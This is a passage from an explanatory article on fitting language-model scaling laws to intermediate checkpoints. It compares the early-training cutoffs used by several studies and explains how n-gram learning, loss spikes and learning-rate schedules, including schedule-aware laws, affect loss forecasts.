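The first stretch of training was an exception. For some model families, including Pythia and Meta's OPT, the error exceeded 15% even with all the data, but fell to between 4% and 10% when Choshen and colleagues left out everything before 10 billion tokens. This improvement matters because an error above 15% is not much better than the 18% that the simple baselines averaged across all families. In preliminary experiments, smaller cutoffs gave noisier results and larger ones made almost no difference.

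A few early points are enough to do this damage. Pythia reaches 10 billion tokens at about step 4,800, which is 3.3% of the run. The suite has extra checkpoints at the beginning, so 15 of the 154 published checkpoints come before that step. If every checkpoint counted equally, nearly 10% of the data would come from the first 3.3% of training. Early losses are also the highest, so they can produce large errors, and squaring those errors gives them even more influence. Choshen and colleagues found the same trends when they repeated their analysis with a measure that limits the influence of large errors, so squaring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

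### Less consistent results elsewhere

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison and were less convinced that intermediate checkpoints help. They used their own models, with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and another group's models, with 5 million to 901 million. They fitted the formula to each set five times, using: only final checkpoints, all checkpoints, and the checkpoints left after dropping the first 10%, 20% or 50% of each run.

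All four fits with intermediate checkpoints came closer to Hoffmann and colleagues' law than the fit with final checkpoints only. Li and colleagues also found that intermediate checkpoints sometimes made the results more stable when other choices changed, such as the fitting method, but they call the effect unreliable because it depended on those choices.

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't really contradict each other. Choshen and colleagues tested predictions against the loss of a held-out model. Li and colleagues looked at how much the fitted law changed and how closely it resembled Hoffmann and colleagues' law, but a law can resemble that one without being accurate for a new set of models.

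They also defined the start of training differently. Dropping the first 10% of a Pythia run removes 30 billion tokens, three times as many as Choshen and colleagues dropped. The second set of models in *(Mis)Fitting* includes runs of 5 million tokens, where a 50% cutoff keeps checkpoints trained on as few as 2.5 million. Some of these checkpoints may still predict mostly from word frequency. A percentage cutoff can therefore remove far more than necessary from long runs while leaving very undertrained checkpoints in short ones.

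A cutoff at a fixed number of tokens has the opposite problem. In DataDecide, the suite for comparing training corpora, a 150-million-parameter model trains on about 15 billion tokens, so a cutoff at 10 billion would discard two-thirds of that run and all of the smallest models' runs.

### Is n-gram learning the cause?

N-gram learning is a plausible reason for the bad early fit. A model can lower its loss quickly by learning common words and phrases, but it learns the rest more slowly. This would make the loss curve steeper early on than later, as in the toy example. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to learn common and easily predicted tokens first, which is compatible with this explanation.

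But the cutoff comes well after the clearest signs of n-gram learning in Pythia.

| Event in a Pythia run | Step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are closest to the unigram distribution | about 256 | 0.5 billion |
| Correlations with bigrams and trigrams peak | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| Learning-rate warm-up ends | 1,430 | 3.0 billion |
| Predictions have moved away from the unigram distribution | about 2,000 | 4.2 billion |
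| Cutoff used by Choshen and colleagues | about 4,800 | 10 billion |

The cutoff comes almost 19 times as late as the unigram peak and nearly five times as late as the bigram peak. If these two phases caused all the trouble, dropping the first 4 or 5 billion tokens should be enough. N-grams could still be responsible, because Michaelov and colleagues found that correlations with longer n-grams peak later, and the bigram subnetworks inside one Pythia model are most accurate at about step 4,000. But 10 billion tokens is a round number that worked across several model families, so its exact position is weak evidence about what is happening inside Pythia.

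Choshen and colleagues themselves emphasise loss spikes. They suggest removing the early part of training because the loss is more likely to jump or rise then. A spike caused by too large an update has nothing to do with n-grams.

They also suggest that the formula may fit early training badly because it doesn't include the learning rate. Because of Pythia's warm-up, 100 million tokens change the model less at the beginning than later on. The smallest Pythia models also have a higher peak learning rate than the largest, and the formula can only account for the resulting difference in loss through the number of parameters.

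A model's early loss can depart from its later trend even when the training data contains no text, and therefore no n-grams. In *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2026) analysed a simple linear model that learns from random numbers. In one simulation, the loss first fell faster than any power law and later settled into one, decreasing in proportion to $T^{-3/4}$, where $T$ is the sum of the learning rates used so far. The model first removed the errors that were easy to correct, and after that the noise from its own updates dominated the loss. Wang, Liu and Chen chose the data to make this contrast strong, so the simulation doesn't show that language models behave the same way.

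Neither Choshen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues separated these causes. Researchers could do so by training the same family of models with several warm-up lengths and measuring both their n-gram correlations and the cutoff that gives the best forecast. If the best cutoff moved with the warm-up but the n-gram peaks did not, the learning rate would be the better explanation. Researchers could also refit the law using only tokens that an n-gram model predicts badly. If n-gram learning is the main problem, the loss on those tokens should follow the formula from an earlier point in training.

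### Why a checkpoint differs from a shorter run

Dropping the beginning doesn't solve a problem that affects the whole run. As with benchmark scores, a checkpoint from a long run isn't equivalent to a completed shorter run on the same amount of text, because its learning rate hasn't fallen yet. After 10 billion tokens, Pythia's learning rate is still within 1% of its peak.

A high learning rate lets a model improve quickly, but it also makes the parameters overshoot and fluctuate around better values. As the learning rate falls, the fluctuations shrink and the loss drops further. An early checkpoint is saved before this drop, so its loss is higher than that of the completed run.

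This too can raise $\beta$. In the toy example, suppose that 1.0 is the excess loss of a run planned to end at 10 billion tokens, and that the 100-billion-token run has an excess loss of 1.1 at its 10-billion-token checkpoint. Using 1.1 instead of 1.0 increases $\beta$ from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowers the forecast for 1,000 billion tokens from 0.25 to 0.23.

For this reason, many earlier studies trained a separate model for every amount of data. Choshen and colleagues deliberately ignored the learning-rate schedule to see whether fitting to intermediate checkpoints, which takes less compute, would work anyway. Their results suggest that the benefit of the extra data usually outweighs the bias. However, some of the checkpoints they used to test their predictions were also intermediate. A law fitted to intermediate checkpoints may predict others like them better than it predicts the final loss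 of a completed run, so the test may somewhat overstate how useful intermediate checkpoints are.

### Laws that include the learning rate

More recent scaling laws try to remove this bias by taking the learning-rate schedule into account. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, replace the number of tokens with the sum of the learning rates and add a correction for every reduction in the rate. For one model size, and with some letters changed to avoid confusion with the first formula, their law is

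$$L(t) = L_0 + a\,\big(S_1(t) + S_W\big)^{-p} - R(t)$$

$$R(t) = b \sum_{k=1}^{t} (\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k)\left[1 - \big(1 + c\,\eta_k^{-g}\, S_k(t)\big)^{-q}\right]$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $S_k(t)$ is the sum of the learning rates from step $k$ to step $t$, and $S_W$ is the sum over the warm-up. $R(t)$ is the extra drop in loss from lowering the learning rate. Each reduction contributes an amount that grows over the following steps and then levels off. The other letters are constants to fit.

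In tests on a 25-million-parameter model, the law with $R(t)$ explained 99.75% of the variance in losses under schedules it had not been fitted to, compared with 83% for a version without $R(t)$. Intermediate losses are also useful for fitting the law. Luo and colleagues fitted it to the full loss curves of two 24,000-step runs and predicted the loss of a 400-million-parameter model after 128,000 steps with an error of 0.007. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the final losses of six runs, the longest of which took 72,000 steps, had an error of 0.024, even though those runs needed almost five times as much compute.

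The law still doesn't describe the start of training. Luo and colleagues count steps from the end of the warm-up, which takes 2,160 steps (about 1.1 billion tokens) in their main experiments. The formula represents the warm-up only by the number $S_W$, and they list the details this leaves out among the likely reasons for the small remaining errors. Their models are probably past the bigram peak by the end of the warm-up, since the OpenWebText models with similar batch sizes generally reached each n-gram phase in fewer steps than Pythia. This comparison is rough because the learning rates and training data may differ.

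Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, go a step further. An update of a given size changes a matrix of small parameters more than a matrix of large ones, so they divide the learning rate by the overall size of the parameter matrix:

$$\eta_k^{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta_k}{\lVert W_k \rVert}$$

When they gave two runs the same effective learning rate at every step after the warm-up, the loss curves differed by only a few thousandths on average, even if the ordinary learning rates were very different. They then used the effective rate in an existing law:

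$$L_k = L_\infty + c_1 (b_1 + t_k)^{-p} + c_2 \sum_{j=0}^{k} (b_2 + t_k - t_j)^{-q} \big(\eta_j^{\text{eff}}\big)^2$$

where $t_k$ is the sum of the effective rates up to step $k$. The second term is what the model has yet to learn, and the third is noise from earlier updates, which gradually fades. The constant $b_1$ keeps the second term finite at the start of training, unlike $B/D^{\beta}$ in the usual formula.

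Liu and colleagues fitted this law to four runs of a 124-million-parameter model and tested it on two others, trained with a method that holds the size of the parameter matrices fixed. The typical error was 0.021, compared with 0.251 for the same law with the ordinary learning rate. But they, too, excluded the beginning of training from the fit, leaving out the first 2,000 of 42,000 steps although the warm-up lasted only 1,000.

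| Study | Part of training left out | Tokens left out | Does the law include the learning rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues | fixed number of tokens | 10 billion | no |
| Li and colleagues | first 10%, 20% or 50%, compared with none | varies with the run | no |
| Luo and colleagues | warm-up of 2,160 steps | about 1.1 billion | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | first 2,000 steps | about 0.26 billion | yes |

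Laws that include the learning rate therefore still need a cutoff to exclude early checkpoints, but they account for the unfinished schedule, which makes checkpoints from the middle of a run much more useful. There is little theoretical reason to expect these laws to work from the first step. Luo and colleagues derive a law similar to theirs for a simple model, but only when the sum of the learning rates is already large. The power laws in Wang, Liu and Chen's analysis also appear only after long training.

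### Choosing a cutoff

The cutoffs in the table range from 0.26 to 10 billion tokens, so none of them is a safe default for a new project. A developer can instead refit the law with several cutoffs and check when the forecast stops changing. The best way to test the forecast is to hold back the last part of the longest available runs, fit the law to the data before it, and see how well the law predicts the part held back. A close match to the points used for fitting isn't enough, since the curve in the toy example matched those points perfectly and was still wrong. The developer should also report the cutoff. Li and colleagues found that only 29 of the 51 papers specified which checkpoints they had used.

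Whether to include early checkpoints in the fit matters less for comparing two training datasets than for predicting a particular loss. If the runs on both datasets use the same model sizes and schedule, early checkpoints may bias both forecasts in the same direction and leave their order unchanged. Choshen and colleagues point out that their error measure may be too strict for such comparisons.

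Some developers may want to skip the smaller models and forecast the large model's final loss from its own first checkpoints. Choshen and colleagues found that a reliable forecast of this kind can require up to 30% of the full run. For Pythia, that is about 90 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as its predictions take to finish moving away from the unigram distribution.
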